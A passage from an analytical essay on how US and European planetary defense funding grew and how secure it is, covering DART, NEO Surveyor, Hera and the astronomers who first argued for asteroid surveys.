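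The White House's $20.8 million matches none of these options. It was twice the cost of the lowest one and less than half of the $50 million the Council thought would finish the job. If the report had determined the amount, the obvious request would have been $50 million. But budget officials often fund part of a recommendation, and the report clearly affected how NASA used the money. In its fiscal 2012 request, NASA said it was following the Council's advice and would analyze asteroid data from the WISE infrared telescope, pay for observations with Pan-STARRS, support the two radars, and study ways to find objects of 140 meters and smaller.

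The National Research Council's report also suggests that the arguments had changed since 2005. New research on explosions in the atmosphere suggested that the Tunguska object might have been only 30 to 50 meters across, not about 70 as earlier estimated. Smaller objects are more common, so an explosion like Tunguska would happen about once in three centuries. The Council called this finding preliminary but still recommended searching for as many objects of that size as possible. By then NASA had also nearly finished the survey of 1-kilometer asteroids, so the program needed a new task. The case for spending more was somewhat stronger in 2010 than in 2005, but probably not enough to explain a fivefold increase.

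NASA's own justification cited both the Council's report and the exploration plans, but its wording is weak evidence for either explanation because officials could have settled on the number first and collected reasons for it afterward. NASA published only summary figures on February 1. SpaceRef's *NASA FY2011 Budget Summary Materials Posted To NASA.Gov* describes the fuller estimates that followed, and the House committee received the detailed justification only about three weeks after the announcement.

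Most likely the Council gave NASA a list of things to buy, and the search for new destinations gave the White House a reason to buy some of them that year. Spaceflight Now reported a remark that with a credible threat "money would flow like water". There was no such threat in 2010, but the reason didn't have to be very strong, because the White House requested an increase of less than 0.1% of NASA's $19 billion budget.

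### The mission to capture an asteroid

By 2013 NASA was planning the Asteroid Redirect Mission, which would capture a small asteroid and bring it close to the Moon, sparing astronauts the long trip to an asteroid in its natural orbit. NASA's *Advancing American Leadership in Space Exploration and Scientific Discovery* (2013) presented the mission as part of the agency's response to Obama's 2010 goal.

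The evidence that an ally brought in the money is much better here than for 2010. NASA doubled its request for asteroid observations and wrote that the results "will support the proposed mission to retrieve an asteroid". Its science and human exploration directorates planned a joint call for proposals for an infrared asteroid telescope that would fly aboard another organization's satellite. On the day of the announcement, the heads of human exploration, science and space technology all issued statements, collected in JPL's *NASA Associate Administrator on Asteroid Initiative* (2013). NASA testified to the House that its plan would draw on all three areas to improve asteroid detection, speed up work on solar electric engines and design the capture equipment.

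The rest of the planetary science budget also strongly suggests that the push for asteroid money came from outside the division. The White House requested $1,217.5 million for the whole division in fiscal 2014, 19% less than the division had received in 2012, while funding for asteroid observations doubled over the same two years. The request was slightly higher than the previous year's, but The Planetary Society's *Chart* attributes the whole increase to the asteroid money and to plutonium costs transferred from the Department of Energy. Planetary scientists who were losing money for Mars and the outer planets had little reason to volunteer more for asteroid surveys.

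NASA's own explanation for the money began with hazardous asteroids and mentioned the capture mission as an additional benefit. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG*, a news report on the 2014 audit, credits both the 2005 survey mandate and the capture mission. *NASA Asteroid Search Program Needs More Structure, Audit Finds*, on Space.com, places the doubling within NASA's wider asteroid initiative. But the mandate had been law for more than seven years by the time of the increase, so it can't explain the timing. The Chelyabinsk explosion came too late to start the increase, though it may have helped it win approval.

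The capture mission needed supporters too. CBS News' *WH seeks funds for NASA to start work on asteroid capture* reported the argument that the mission would answer whether humans could "do something to protect the planet". Human spaceflight brought money to the asteroid survey and in return gained a purpose that the public could easily understand.

Congress and the White House ended the capture mission in 2017, as Hess notes in *Trump Urges Congress for Money to Defend Earth Against Disastrous Asteroids*. If the survey's funding had still depended on the mission, it should have fallen back to about $20 million, the level NASA had once planned. Instead, asteroid observations got $43.9 million in 2017, and their budget fell to $35 million in 2018 before rising to $59 million in 2019.

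One reason may be that many groups were receiving the money by then. When the budget was $4 million a year, the program funded fewer than 20 separate efforts, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. By 2013 it had 64 grants, contracts and other awards, nine of them worth more than $1 million a year. Every observatory and research team with an award had an interest in keeping it. So the program seems to have needed an ally to win a larger budget, but much less help to keep it.

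### DART and a laboratory with a gap in its schedule

Congress began the third increase before the White House requested it. From 2012 to 2016, the asteroid program received exactly what the White House requested each year. It received $10 million more than the request in 2017 and $26 million more in 2018. DART, the mission to ram an asteroid, benefited most, though NASA didn't formally propose it until its fiscal 2019 budget request.

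Dreier explains this by pointing to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART and would build the spacecraft. The laboratory was finishing the Parker Solar Probe, a mission to the Sun, and had no planetary mission of its own to follow it. It was contributing to Europa Clipper, a mission to one of Jupiter's moons, but another laboratory led that work. Its engineers would soon need another spacecraft to build, and DART was ready. Maryland's members of Congress had an interest in keeping those engineers employed, and they were well placed to help because Senator Barbara Mikulski was the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee until she retired in January 2017.

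This story is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Dreier says only that the interest in Congress "likely" came from the laboratory's situation, and he cites no letter, amendment or vote. His own figures suggest that NASA was keener on the mission than his account implies. DART received $6.4 million in 2016, when Congress added nothing to the request. It received $16.1 million in 2017, and the extra $10 million from Congress could have covered less than two thirds of that. NASA was already paying for some of the design work itself, so Congress probably sped up a mission that NASA already wanted.

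The White House proposed the next big increase. President Trump's first request, for fiscal 2018, kept the asteroid program at $50 million, just as Obama's first request had left its budget unchanged. Trump's second request, made after Congress had begun adding money, raised it to $150 million. Hess reported that about $100 million of that was for DART. The mission had supporters within NASA as well. Thomas Zurbuchen, the agency's science chief from late 2016, liked DART, which was cheap and quick by NASA's standards. It would also test equipment that other parts of NASA had developed, including an ion engine from the Glenn Research Center in Ohio, so engineers outside Maryland had a stake in it.

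Most of the jump in 2019 paid for one spacecraft, DART. Total spending rose by $116.5 million between 2014 and 2019, with DART accounting for $98 million of that and the base program for the other $18.5 million. In 2018, spending on DART more than doubled while spending on the base program fell by a fifth. For most of those years, spending on the search itself grew slowly or not at all, even though a chart of the total would show rapid growth.

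In fiscal 2018 NASA moved asteroid observations out of a general research account and gave planetary defense its own budget line, alongside the Mars program, a change that mattered beyond DART. The National Research Council had recommended in 2010 that work on the asteroid hazard not compete with basic research for money. The team behind NEO Surveyor, then called NEOCam, entered it several times in NASA's Discovery program, a competition for mid-priced planetary missions, and it never won. The judges were looking for the best science, which put a telescope for counting dangerous asteroids at a disadvantage against missions designed to answer questions about planets. The Planetary Society's slides list this difficulty among their conclusions. The telescope made real progress only after planetary defense had its own line, which suggests that scientific merit didn't drive the growth.

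### How much one budget can prove

The ally explanation fits the 2014 increase very well, DART fairly well, and the 2010 request only in part. But it counts human spaceflight, a laboratory in Maryland and engineers in Ohio all as allies, and since nearly all new public money benefits somebody, a historian could find an ally behind almost any increase. A proper test would need cases in which planetary defense had strong allies and got nothing, or got money without any. Fiscal 2011 isn't a clear test, because although the White House and NASA both wanted an increase that didn't arrive, the cause was a general deadlock over the federal budget, which affected programs however strong their allies were.

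Yearly budget figures help rule out explanations, because an event can't have caused a budget decision made before it, and a condition that was present throughout can't by itself explain a sudden jump. The second point applies to individual champions. The Planetary Society stresses in its slides how much depends on individual initiative, and it may well be right. But Lindley Johnson ran NASA's asteroid program from 2003 and was still the agency's planetary defense officer in 2018, so he was there for the flat years as well as the jumps. People like him may explain why a plan was ready when an opportunity came, but not why the opportunity came when it did.

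Several things changed before each of the three jumps in the budget, so the series can't show what would have happened without any one of them. Perhaps the Council's report would have brought in the $20 million, a year or two later, without any plan to send astronauts to an asteroid. Much of the published analysis also comes from Dreier or his colleagues at an organization that lobbies for this money. He knows the budget process far better than most outside observers, but he has an interest in lessons that advocates can use.

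### What Europe funded

Europe is a second case. Ministers from the member countries of the European Space Agency (ESA) meet about every three years, and each country decides how much to contribute to planetary defense missions. ESA then tries to give each country's companies contracts roughly in proportion to what the country paid. A mission therefore needs governments whose companies want to build it, which makes industry support close to a formal requirement.

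ESA had worked on a deflection test well before DART. Its Don Quijote concept would have sent one spacecraft to hit an asteroid and another to observe the impact. The concept impressed the National Research Council in 2010, but the council noted that it had no funding. Later, ESA and NASA divided the work. NASA's DART would hit the asteroid, and ESA's Asteroid Impact Mission (AIM) would observe the collision from nearby.

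At a meeting in Lucerne in December 2016, the ministers didn't provide enough money for AIM, but they gave more than €400 million extra to ExoMars, a Mars program that was late and over budget. Three years later, in Seville, they approved Hera, which would travel to the same asteroid and measure the results of DART's impact.

The scientific case for Hera was, if anything, weaker than the case for AIM, because Hera would miss the collision and arrive years later. On scientific grounds, ministers should have preferred AIM, which they had turned down.

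DART's status had changed much more. At the time of the Lucerne meeting, it was still a design that NASA hadn't formally proposed. By the Seville meeting, NASA was building it and spending nearly $100 million a year on it. European ministers could be fairly confident that the impact would happen and that only ESA would have a spacecraft there to study it in detail. That fits the ally explanation, with NASA as the ally. A German company, OHB, later won the contract to lead Hera's construction, but this is little evidence of motives, because the main contributors would have received work under ESA's rules anyway.

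An asteroid's near miss in July 2019, four months before the Seville meeting, may also have made ministers a little more willing to pay. Astronomers found the asteroid only on the day it flew past. It can't have inspired Hera, because by then ESA had already spent more than two years turning AIM into that mission.

The coming flyby of Apophis, the asteroid that caused the scare of 2004, clearly mattered for Ramses, ESA's next asteroid mission. Apophis will pass about 32,000 kilometers above Earth's surface on April 13, 2029. Earth's gravity may stretch the asteroid and shake its surface, and Ramses is supposed to travel alongside and watch. ESA began preparing the mission in 2024, and ministers approved it at a meeting in Bremen in November 2025. The scare over 2024 YR4 fell between those dates and may have helped, though ESA had proposed Ramses before anyone discovered that asteroid.

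The flyby gave ministers a deadline, which asteroid advocates rarely have. Ramses has to leave Earth in 2028 to be worth building, so putting off the decision would have amounted to rejecting the mission. The deadline wasn't enough by itself, since NASA faced the same flyby and didn't have the money for a new mission. ESA had a design it could adapt from Hera, companies that had just built one such spacecraft, and a partner in Japan's space agency.

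## Whether the funding is secure

NASA spent about ninety times as much on planetary defense in 2024 as in 2008, but that funding could still be cut, and even steady funding could be too small for the job. Since 2025, the White House has twice asked Congress to cut NASA's science funding almost in half, which has been a serious test of whether the money for planetary defense will last.

### Two proposals to halve NASA science

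The first proposal, in the May 2025 budget request for fiscal 2026, would have cut NASA science by 47%, but it included $304.2 million for planetary defense, up from $296.7 million in 2024, according to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary*. The Planetary Science Division as a whole would have lost almost a third of its 2024 budget.

Most of the planetary defense money was for NEO Surveyor, the infrared telescope that NASA was already building. The White House also supported at least one other spacecraft at a similar stage, requesting $494.1 million for Dragonfly, a rotorcraft that will explore Saturn's moon Titan, up from $360.0 million in 2024. Dragonfly has nothing to do with protecting Earth, so the NEO Surveyor figure may show only that officials don't like to abandon a half-built spacecraft.

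The base program of telescopes, orbit calculation and research is more revealing, because it has no launch date to protect it. Its budget would have fallen from $41.0 million to $38.0 million, a 7% cut that NASA attributed to "cost efficiencies", while the division's main fund for research grants would have lost 28%. So asteroid observation got some protection that ordinary planetary research didn't.

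Congress rejected nearly all of the cuts. In January 2026 the House passed a spending bill by 397 to 28, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15. The bill gave NASA science $7.25 billion, about 1% less than the year before, as Kiraly (2026) reports in *You just saved NASA's budget*. NEO Surveyor got $300.0 million, $33.7 million more than the White House had requested. If the rest of the planetary defense program gets about as much as in recent years, the total would be roughly $340 million, probably the highest yet.

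Advocates had also worried that the White House would refuse to spend what Congress granted, since its budget director had called appropriations a "ceiling, not a floor". The law therefore requires NASA to spend "no less than" the stated amount on each science division. NASA could still obey that clause while moving money from asteroids to other planetary science, but Kiraly says the law also makes the detailed instructions that came with it binding.

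Congress gave $20.0 million to OSIRIS-APEX, a mission the White House wanted to end. The spacecraft returned samples of the asteroid Bennu in 2023 and should reach Apophis in June 2029, shortly after Apophis passes Earth. The mission's lead scientist credits its rescue to its usefulness for planetary defense. That may have helped, but Kiraly lists 11 planetary projects that the White House wanted to cancel, and Congress funded ten of them, including spacecraft at Jupiter and beyond Pluto. Only Mars Sample Return, a plan to bring Martian rocks to Earth, got nothing. OSIRIS-APEX would therefore probably have survived without any connection to planetary defense. NASA's planetary defense office neither pays for the mission nor manages it, so the rescue is weak evidence of how secure that office's budget is.

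The campaign against the cuts defended NASA science in general. The Planetary Society's *NASA is funded. Now what?* reports that supporters sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages and that NASA had not terminated any active science mission by the end of 2025. Planetary defense benefited from belonging to a large and popular agency, whereas a small program with a separate budget would have had to find its own supporters.

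In April 2026 the White House again proposed cutting NASA science, by 46% for fiscal 2027. In *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, Dreier (2026) counted 53 missions that the proposal would probably end. He had to compare it line by line with the previous year's request because most of those missions no longer appeared in the tables. The proposal still listed NEO Surveyor, along with Dragonfly and the Roman Space Telescope. Dreier points out that all three began under earlier administrations and were due to launch within two years.

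The House appropriations committee answered in May with $6.0 billion for science. It left planetary science funding almost unchanged and set aside $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor to keep the launch on schedule, according to Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026). This amount is less than the $305.5 million NASA had planned for the year, but Congress had already provided extra in 2026. Over the two years, the project would get $583.7 million, about $12 million more than NASA had planned.

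On November 12 a Senate subcommittee proposed $7.43 billion for NASA science in 2027, slightly more than in 2026. Neither the House bill nor the Senate bill had come to a vote in its full chamber by then, according to *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026). NASA has been operating since October under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026. As of early December, the final amount for 2027 is still undecided, though the White House and the House committee both want to finish NEO Surveyor.

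### How NEO Surveyor lost two years

NEO Surveyor's funding was much less secure before NASA committed to building it. In fiscal 2021 NASA gave the project less than it had requested, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. In fiscal 2023 the project needed $174.2 million but received $90 million.

| NASA approval | Expected total cost | Expected launch |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021, to begin preliminary design | $896 million to $991 million | February to June 2026 |
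| November 2022, to begin final design and construction | $1,595 million | No later than June 2028 |

In 2023 the project received about half of the money it needed, so it kept working on the telescope's instrument, the riskiest part, and put off the spacecraft that would carry it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then had to renegotiate its contracts with two companies. The new terms added $136 million to the cost, more than the $84 million the project had gone without in 2023, and the launch slipped by a year and a half.

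The auditors blame unstable funding for the growth in the total cost. It was probably the main cause, but perhaps not the only one. The 2021 figure was a preliminary range, and agencies usually estimate more carefully before making a formal commitment. When NASA committed to a development cost and schedule in November 2022, it calculated an 86% chance of meeting them, so it had included a fair amount of margin for problems.

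The timing of the 2023 shortfall is surprising. The fiscal year began on October 1, 2022, five days after planetary defense had its greatest public success, when DART hit its asteroid. The Planetary Science Division also received $3.2 billion that year, its largest budget of any year from 2021 to 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). NASA had other priorities. An internal review described by the NASA Office of Inspector General found planetary defense at a disadvantage against prominent programs such as Mars Sample Return and the Perseverance rover.

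By 2026 the division's budget had fallen by 21%, yet NEO Surveyor received more than three times as much as in 2023, so the size of the budget clearly didn't decide the mission's funding. The better explanation is that NASA had by then promised Congress a cost and a launch date, and had spent hundreds of millions of dollars that it would lose by canceling the mission. NEO Surveyor also benefited because Mars Sample Return, which had received $310 million in 2024, no longer competed for the money.

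An asteroid telescope is unusually easy to postpone before a commitment of that kind. Astronomers have found about 45% of the estimated population of near-Earth objects of 140 meters or more, and an object that size hits Earth about once in 20,000 years. The chance that an undiscovered one hits during a two-year delay is therefore about 1 in 18,000. An official who postpones the telescope will almost certainly never have to answer for it, but one who delays a Mars mission will immediately face complaints from its scientists.

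Even after the commitment, the project had little money for unexpected costs. Congress had capped most discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget it sets each year, for 2024 and 2025, and NASA gave the project no cost reserves until 2025. By March of that year, the reserves were smaller than the cost of the project's known risks. Wildfires near the laboratory in January had also put the telescope team behind schedule.

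Two months later, NASA cited "excellent cost performance" as a reason for spending less on NEO Surveyor in 2026 than it would have otherwise. Both accounts can be right. The expected development cost was 3% below NASA's commitment, because a cheaper launch, a cheaper spacecraft and other savings more than offset a 40% increase in the cost of the instrument. But the project still had no reserve if something else went wrong that year. Congress's extra $33.7 million in 2026 should have made this less of a problem.

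### The base program has stopped growing

NEO Surveyor accounts for so much of the budget that the total is a poor guide to funding for everything else. The table below lists NEO Surveyor and the rest of the budget separately, in millions of dollars. NASA published the figures with its 2026 budget request, so those for later years are plans that Congress has not approved. The table leaves out 2025 because NASA gave no breakdown for that year.

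| Fiscal year | NEO Surveyor | Base program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (actual budget) | 255.7 | 41.0 | 296.7 |
| 2026 (request) | 266.3 | 38.0 | 304.2 |
| 2027 (projected) | 305.5 | 40.8 | 346.3 |
| 2028 (projected) | 37.1 | 44.0 | 81.0 |
| 2029 (projected) | 33.1 | 51.0 | 84.1 |
| 2030 (projected) | 33.0 | 41.0 | 74.0 |

In 2014, before NASA began spending on DART, the base program made up the whole planetary defense budget of $40.5 million. In 2024 the program received $41.0 million, but consumer prices had risen by about a third, so it could buy roughly a quarter less. NEO Surveyor accounts for almost all of the increase in planetary defense spending between those two years.

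The rise from $3 million to $300 million therefore has two parts. Funding for the base program grew quickly until 2014 and then stayed at about that level. The rest of the increase went to one spacecraft and then to a much more expensive one.

Most of the projected fall in planetary defense funding, from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81.0 million in 2028, comes from NASA finishing construction of NEO Surveyor. The remaining $33 million to $37 million a year for NEO Surveyor pays for operating it, which is as much a part of the continuing search for asteroids as running a telescope in Arizona. If operations count as part of the base program, NASA plans to spend about $80 million a year on continuing work after the launch, roughly twice what it spent in 2024.

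However, NASA has planned funding for only part of the search. The mission is scheduled to end in September 2033, after a survey of about five years, but finding 90% of the 140-meter objects will take ten to 12 years of operation, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. So NASA will have to extend the mission and find new money for it, probably for longer than the original survey lasted. Extended missions are vulnerable to cuts. Dreier found that nearly half of the 53 missions threatened in the 2027 request were already past their original end dates. NEO Surveyor's supporters have protected it so far by arguing that it is nearly ready to launch, but they won't be able to use that argument by then. They will have to argue that an unfinished survey is worth finishing, which they had trouble doing for most of the past twenty years.

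### One full-time employee and aging telescopes

The base program's lack of growth shows in the staffing of the office that runs it. In May 2025 the Planetary Defense Coordination Office had one full-time civil servant, one contractor, and part-time help from others, equivalent to about three full-time employees, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. The office had averaged about 4.5 since its creation in 2016, so it shrank while its budget grew several times over. The Inspector General's office had criticized NASA in 2014 for leaving the program to a single executive, and in 2025 it concluded that the situation was much the same.

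A small staff isn't necessarily a sign of neglect, because NASA's laboratories, universities and contractors do most of the work, and another office in the Planetary Science Division manages the construction of NEO Surveyor. But NASA's 2023 planetary defense plan contains 42 tasks, and the auditors judged that the coordination office didn't have enough people to oversee them. Officials elsewhere in NASA sometimes didn't know they had tasks under the plan.

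NASA's Office of Technology, Policy, and Strategy had already described the shortage of staff and the competition for money in a July 2023 draft review of planetary defense. NASA never released the review because its authors expected opposition from the science directorate and the agency's leaders. In March 2025, NASA announced that it was closing the office that had written the review. The planetary defense office wrote its own plan in September 2023, asking for a more senior head and two new positions, but NASA had not acted on it by January 2025. One official told the auditors that the division wanted a more senior head for the office, but that other positions in the science directorate came first.

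The equipment NASA uses to search for near-Earth objects was more than 21 years old on average. The two cameras at Pan-STARRS in Hawaii need replacing, and manufacturers no longer supply some of the parts. Many of the few people who run the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona may retire soon, but its grants aren't designed to pay for training their successors. A flat budget ordinarily leads to problems like these, which are easy to overlook because they develop gradually.

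Limited funding may already have reduced discoveries. Astronomers found almost 500 new objects of at least 140 meters in 2014, and about 400 in 2024. Old equipment could explain part of the decline, and the auditors also mention the weather. But surveys usually find the brightest and nearest objects first, so later ones should be harder to find even with equipment in perfect condition. The figures can't show how much of the decline more money would have prevented.

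The shortage will matter more when the new telescopes start finding asteroids. NEO Surveyor and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a large new telescope in Chile that other agencies paid for, should increase the number of detected objects about tenfold. Other observatories have to observe many of these objects again to determine their orbits and physical properties. Radar is particularly useful for this, because a few minutes of measurements can greatly improve an orbit. But the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico collapsed in 2020. The main antenna of the remaining radar, at Goldstone in California, is scheduled to be out of service from 2026 to 2028, and even in a normal year it can observe only 40 to 60 near-Earth objects. NASA plans to spend $44.0 million on the whole base program in 2028, just $3 million more than in 2024. That seems unlikely to pay for following up ten times as many discoveries.

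### No spacecraft after NEO Surveyor

When the auditors reported in 2025, NASA had planned no new planetary defense mission after NEO Surveyor, though scientists had proposed several. In their latest ten-year plan for planetary science, they asked for a spacecraft that could quickly fly past a threatening asteroid and inspect it. Others wanted more deflection tests, or a launch every two years.

The NASA Office of Inspector General traces the gap partly to a standoff inside NASA. The planetary defense office says it can't write a realistic long-term plan without knowing how much money it will have. The science directorate says it can't promise money without a detailed plan. Both complaints are reasonable, but an office with about three employees is poorly equipped to write the plan first.

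NASA accepted five of the audit's six recommendations and partly accepted the other. It promised a better management structure by March 2026 and a long-range plan for planetary defense by March 2027. Even if that plan leads to a new mission, that mission will come too late to prevent a gap. NEO Surveyor grew out of a design study from August 2016 and will launch at least 11 years later. A simpler spacecraft could be ready much sooner, but probably not by 2028, when the budget is due to fall.

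A gap between missions also weakens political support. A spacecraft project employs engineers, brings contracts to particular states, and gives legislators something to defend. In 2026 and 2027 the committees named NEO Surveyor and specified an amount for it. The base program is spread over dozens of smaller grants and contracts, so a small cut to each would attract much less notice. Once NEO Surveyor has launched, planetary defense will have a smaller budget and fewer people with a strong reason to fight for it.

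### Escape, or a low base with a spacecraft on top?

Planetary defense funding has lasted fairly well. After 2014 the base program went through years without a serious asteroid scare, three changes of president, the end of the mission to capture an asteroid, and a proposal to cut NASA science by 47%. It lost some purchasing power but never fell back to anywhere near its 2009 level of $4 million. Downs expected that programs founded while interest is high would often survive after it faded, and planetary defense fits that pattern much better than the usual panic-neglect cycle.

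This record is only limited evidence that the funding is secure. The base program costs about 0.2% of NASA's budget, too little to be the first target for anyone trying to save billions. The larger sums began only around 2019, and NEO Surveyor's shortfall in 2023 shows that they could shrink suddenly even when the program was popular and the division had plenty of money.

The program's funding is clearly inadequate. Congress set a 2020 deadline for the survey, and more than four years later NASA had found less than half of the objects. Three options that the National Research Council set out in 2010 give some idea of the shortfall. The base program received $41.0 million in 2024, worth about $28 million at 2010 prices. That is well above the Council's $10 million option and well below the $50 million it thought could complete the survey by 2030.

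The total for 2024 was roughly $205 million at 2010 prices, close to the Council's most ambitious option of $250 million a year. That option included a space mission to test deflection, and NASA has carried one out. But the Council wanted the country to spend at that level for most of a decade. On current plans, NASA will have done so for about four years, mainly to build one telescope that will start work long after the deadline.

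Planetary defense avoided the funding collapse that usually follows a panic, partly because there was never much of a panic. But it still suffered a slower neglect, keeping its funding for years while gradually falling behind its task. The large budgets of the 2020s interrupted this neglect without ending it. A harder test will begin in 2028. The case that this funding is secure will be much stronger if NASA keeps paying for both the ground telescopes and NEO Surveyor until the survey is complete, perhaps around 2040, with no new spacecraft to build and no frightening asteroid in the news.

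## The scientists and advocates behind the program

Once NEO Surveyor is in orbit and no company has a planetary defense spacecraft left to build, the search for asteroids will again rely heavily on the astronomers who first asked for it. They are a scientific constituency, a group of researchers who study a risk, argue for work on it and depend on its funding. A few of them persuaded Congress to take impacts seriously and had a plan with a cost estimate by 1992. Much of the money took almost twenty more years to arrive, partly because many of their colleagues in planetary science didn't want to pay for the work.

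### How impacts became a respectable subject

Scientists had warned about impacts long before 1980. The Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson described the danger in 1941, nine years after the discovery of the first asteroid known to cross Earth's orbit. In the late 1960s an engineering class at MIT worked out what to do if the asteroid Icarus were heading for Earth. Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist who took part in much of the history he describes, writes in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) that nobody in government took up the idea.

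In June 1980, the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues published a paper arguing that an impact killed the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of rock with far more iridium than Earth's surface normally contains. Iridium is much more common in meteorites. That same month, NASA's outside advisers held a retreat on Martha's Vineyard to look for new themes for the agency, and one group suggested the danger of impacts.

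Chapman knows of no evidence that the Alvarez paper on the dinosaurs inspired the advisers. Planetary scientists already had their own reasons to think about impacts by then. Spacecraft had photographed craters on Mars and Mercury, and geologists had used Moon rocks to work out how often craters form. Eugene Shoemaker, the geologist who had shown that Meteor Crater in Arizona came from an impact, had been searching for near-Earth asteroids with Eleanor Helin since about 1973. The Alvarez paper gave these scientists a famous example of what an impact could do.

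The retreat led to a NASA workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981, which Shoemaker chaired. Some of its members estimated that an impact had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying civilization in any year, though they thought this figure extremely uncertain. Later in the decade, Chapman and Morrison pointed out in *Risk to Civilization* that it was still higher than some risks that modern societies refuse to accept.

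The members drafted a 90-page report, but NASA never released it. Some people suspected that the agency was nervous about the report's discussion of nuclear explosives, and one member did worry that such talk could destabilize relations with the Soviet Union. Chapman interviewed Shoemaker, several members and the NASA official in charge, and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report. The program had so few advocates that one person's workload could delay it by years. In 1995 Shoemaker's second report, on how to carry out a ten-year survey, came nearly a year late, largely because he was again too busy. By then the public had lost interest in the comet that hit Jupiter, and control of the House had changed hands.

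Other scientists were wary of the subject too. In 1988 Chapman and David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, asked to present a paper on the present-day impact hazard at a conference on mass extinctions. The organizers at first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the dinosaurs, but allowed a poster after an appeal. A few years later *Science* declined to send a longer paper of theirs to reviewers, and *Nature* published it in 1994.

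They had more success in Washington. On June 26, 1989, Morrison spoke to about 25 congressional staff members, including Terry Dawson, who worked for Representative George Brown on the House science committee. When the aerospace engineers' society lobbied for a study the next year, Dawson drafted the instruction to NASA at Brown's request. Congress ordered studies of the danger before any peer-reviewed journal had published a technical article on the modern hazard. By Chapman's account, the first such article appeared in 1992.

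### The giggle factor

Advocates used the term "giggle factor" for the public's tendency to treat asteroid impacts as a joke. Columnists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for telling an audience of aerospace engineers that the hazard concerned him, and he was reportedly angry with the aide who arranged the speech. Lindley Johnson, who later ran NASA's program, told Davis for *Risky business* (2021), "We got laughed at a lot." As late as 2003, an official at the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development called the giggle factor the biggest barrier to action (Lyman, 2003, *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*).

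False alarms made the problem worse. In December 1989 a Chinese news agency mistranslated an American report about a talk by Chapman and Morrison, and announced that an asteroid was about to hit China. The agency withdrew the story within hours, but the national evening news had already led with it.

The astronomers responded mainly by quantifying the hazard. They multiplied the small chance of a large impact by its enormous death toll and got an average of hundreds of deaths a year worldwide, comparable to the toll of some familiar natural disasters. They also made modest claims. Chapman thought the search was worth its cost, but he opposed building defenses in advance and thought many other hazards deserved more urgent attention. He had received no money to study impacts, which made it harder to accuse him of inventing a threat to fund his own research.

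Ridicule probably slowed the program, but that explanation is convenient for advocates because it blames their audience. NASA began its observations program in 1998 and Congress passed the 140-meter mandate in 2005, while people apparently still ridiculed the idea. Cost also gave NASA a reason to resist in the early 1990s. The workshop Morrison led had proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. According to Chapman, Wesley Huntress, who became NASA's head of space science, saw the hazard as a competitor to the basic research he favored. NASA printed few copies of the workshop's report and issued no press release about it.

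### Astronomers and weapons scientists

Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, has criticized how the astronomers presented the threat. In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), she argues that they described asteroids through stories in which technology saves the world. Such stories need someone to destroy or divert the asteroid, and the people with suitable technology were largely weapons scientists, especially those working on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program of the 1980s. In her view, the stories drew the astronomers toward these scientists and helped make weapons in space seem legitimate.

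The two groups had many contacts. Participants at the Snowmass workshop discussed nuclear explosives in 1981, ten years before the weapons laboratories took much interest. In January 1992 NASA held its second workshop, on stopping asteroids, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and more joint meetings followed. Morrison also wrote a book chapter with Edward Teller, the physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and championed missile defense.

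The astronomers remember these meetings largely as arguments. Morrison (2003) published notes that he and Chapman had written about the meetings. At Los Alamos, the weapons scientists relied on a paper by Teller's protégé Lowell Wood, who wrote that any asteroid larger than 4 meters could get through the atmosphere and that such objects killed hundreds of people a year on average. Morrison and Shoemaker explained that the atmosphere stops objects that small. Nobody asked them a question, and most of the weapons scientists who spoke after them kept describing how to shoot down 4-meter asteroids. Some astronomers noticed that 4 meters was about the size of a ballistic missile. Chapman later asked the organizers to leave his name off the report's author list.

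In the spring of 1993 the two groups met again at Erice, in Sicily. Teller wanted to test nuclear explosives on real asteroids. Shoemaker and all the astronomers from the survey group opposed him, and so did Pete Worden, the Air Force officer who had organized the meeting. After heated arguments they agreed on a statement that "many" of them thought building and testing such systems could wait for a specific threat. Teller was almost the only person there who disagreed. But within about a year of the Los Alamos meeting, he had come to accept that small objects weren't the problem and that a survey from the ground made sense.

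Mellor's evidence comes from published texts and records of meetings, which can show how the astronomers described asteroids and whom they met, but can't easily show that the stories caused the meetings. A simpler cause in 1992 was that the House had told NASA to study ways of destroying or diverting asteroids, and the NASA official in charge invited his former colleagues from the weapons laboratories. Morrison says the organizers added the astronomers at the last minute. Moving from finding asteroids to deflecting them also makes practical sense, because a warning is much more useful if someone can act on it.

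But the astronomers' opposition to nuclear tests doesn't refute Mellor. A scientist can argue against a bomb at a conference and still make the idea more respectable by attending. Morrison (2008), in *NEO News (06/25/08) Burger Bar that Saved the World*, says that two meetings in 1993 closed much of the rift between the communities. This is close to what Mellor describes, though Morrison considers it an achievement. His and Chapman's accounts are also recollections by people with reputations to protect.

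The astronomer Carl Sagan's position suggests that people could support a search without supporting weapons. He feared that a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one toward it, and he debated Teller about this in 1993. Yet he and Steven Ostro wrote in a 1994 essay, now online as Sagan and Ostro (2022), that better assessment of the hazard was "well worth doing", especially because it was so cheap. Mellor seems right that the two communities grew closer, but her explanation for this is less convincing.

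The weapons scientists both helped and hurt the cause. The organizers at Los Alamos kept reporters out, and newspapers then suggested that Cold War scientists were looking for a new enemy. Chapman thinks the controversy was one reason NASA kept its distance from the subject. But the military had good telescopes and cameras, and by mid-1998 a program run by Lincoln Laboratory with Defense Department support was making more than half of the world's near-Earth object discoveries.

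### Brown, the Planetary Society and B612

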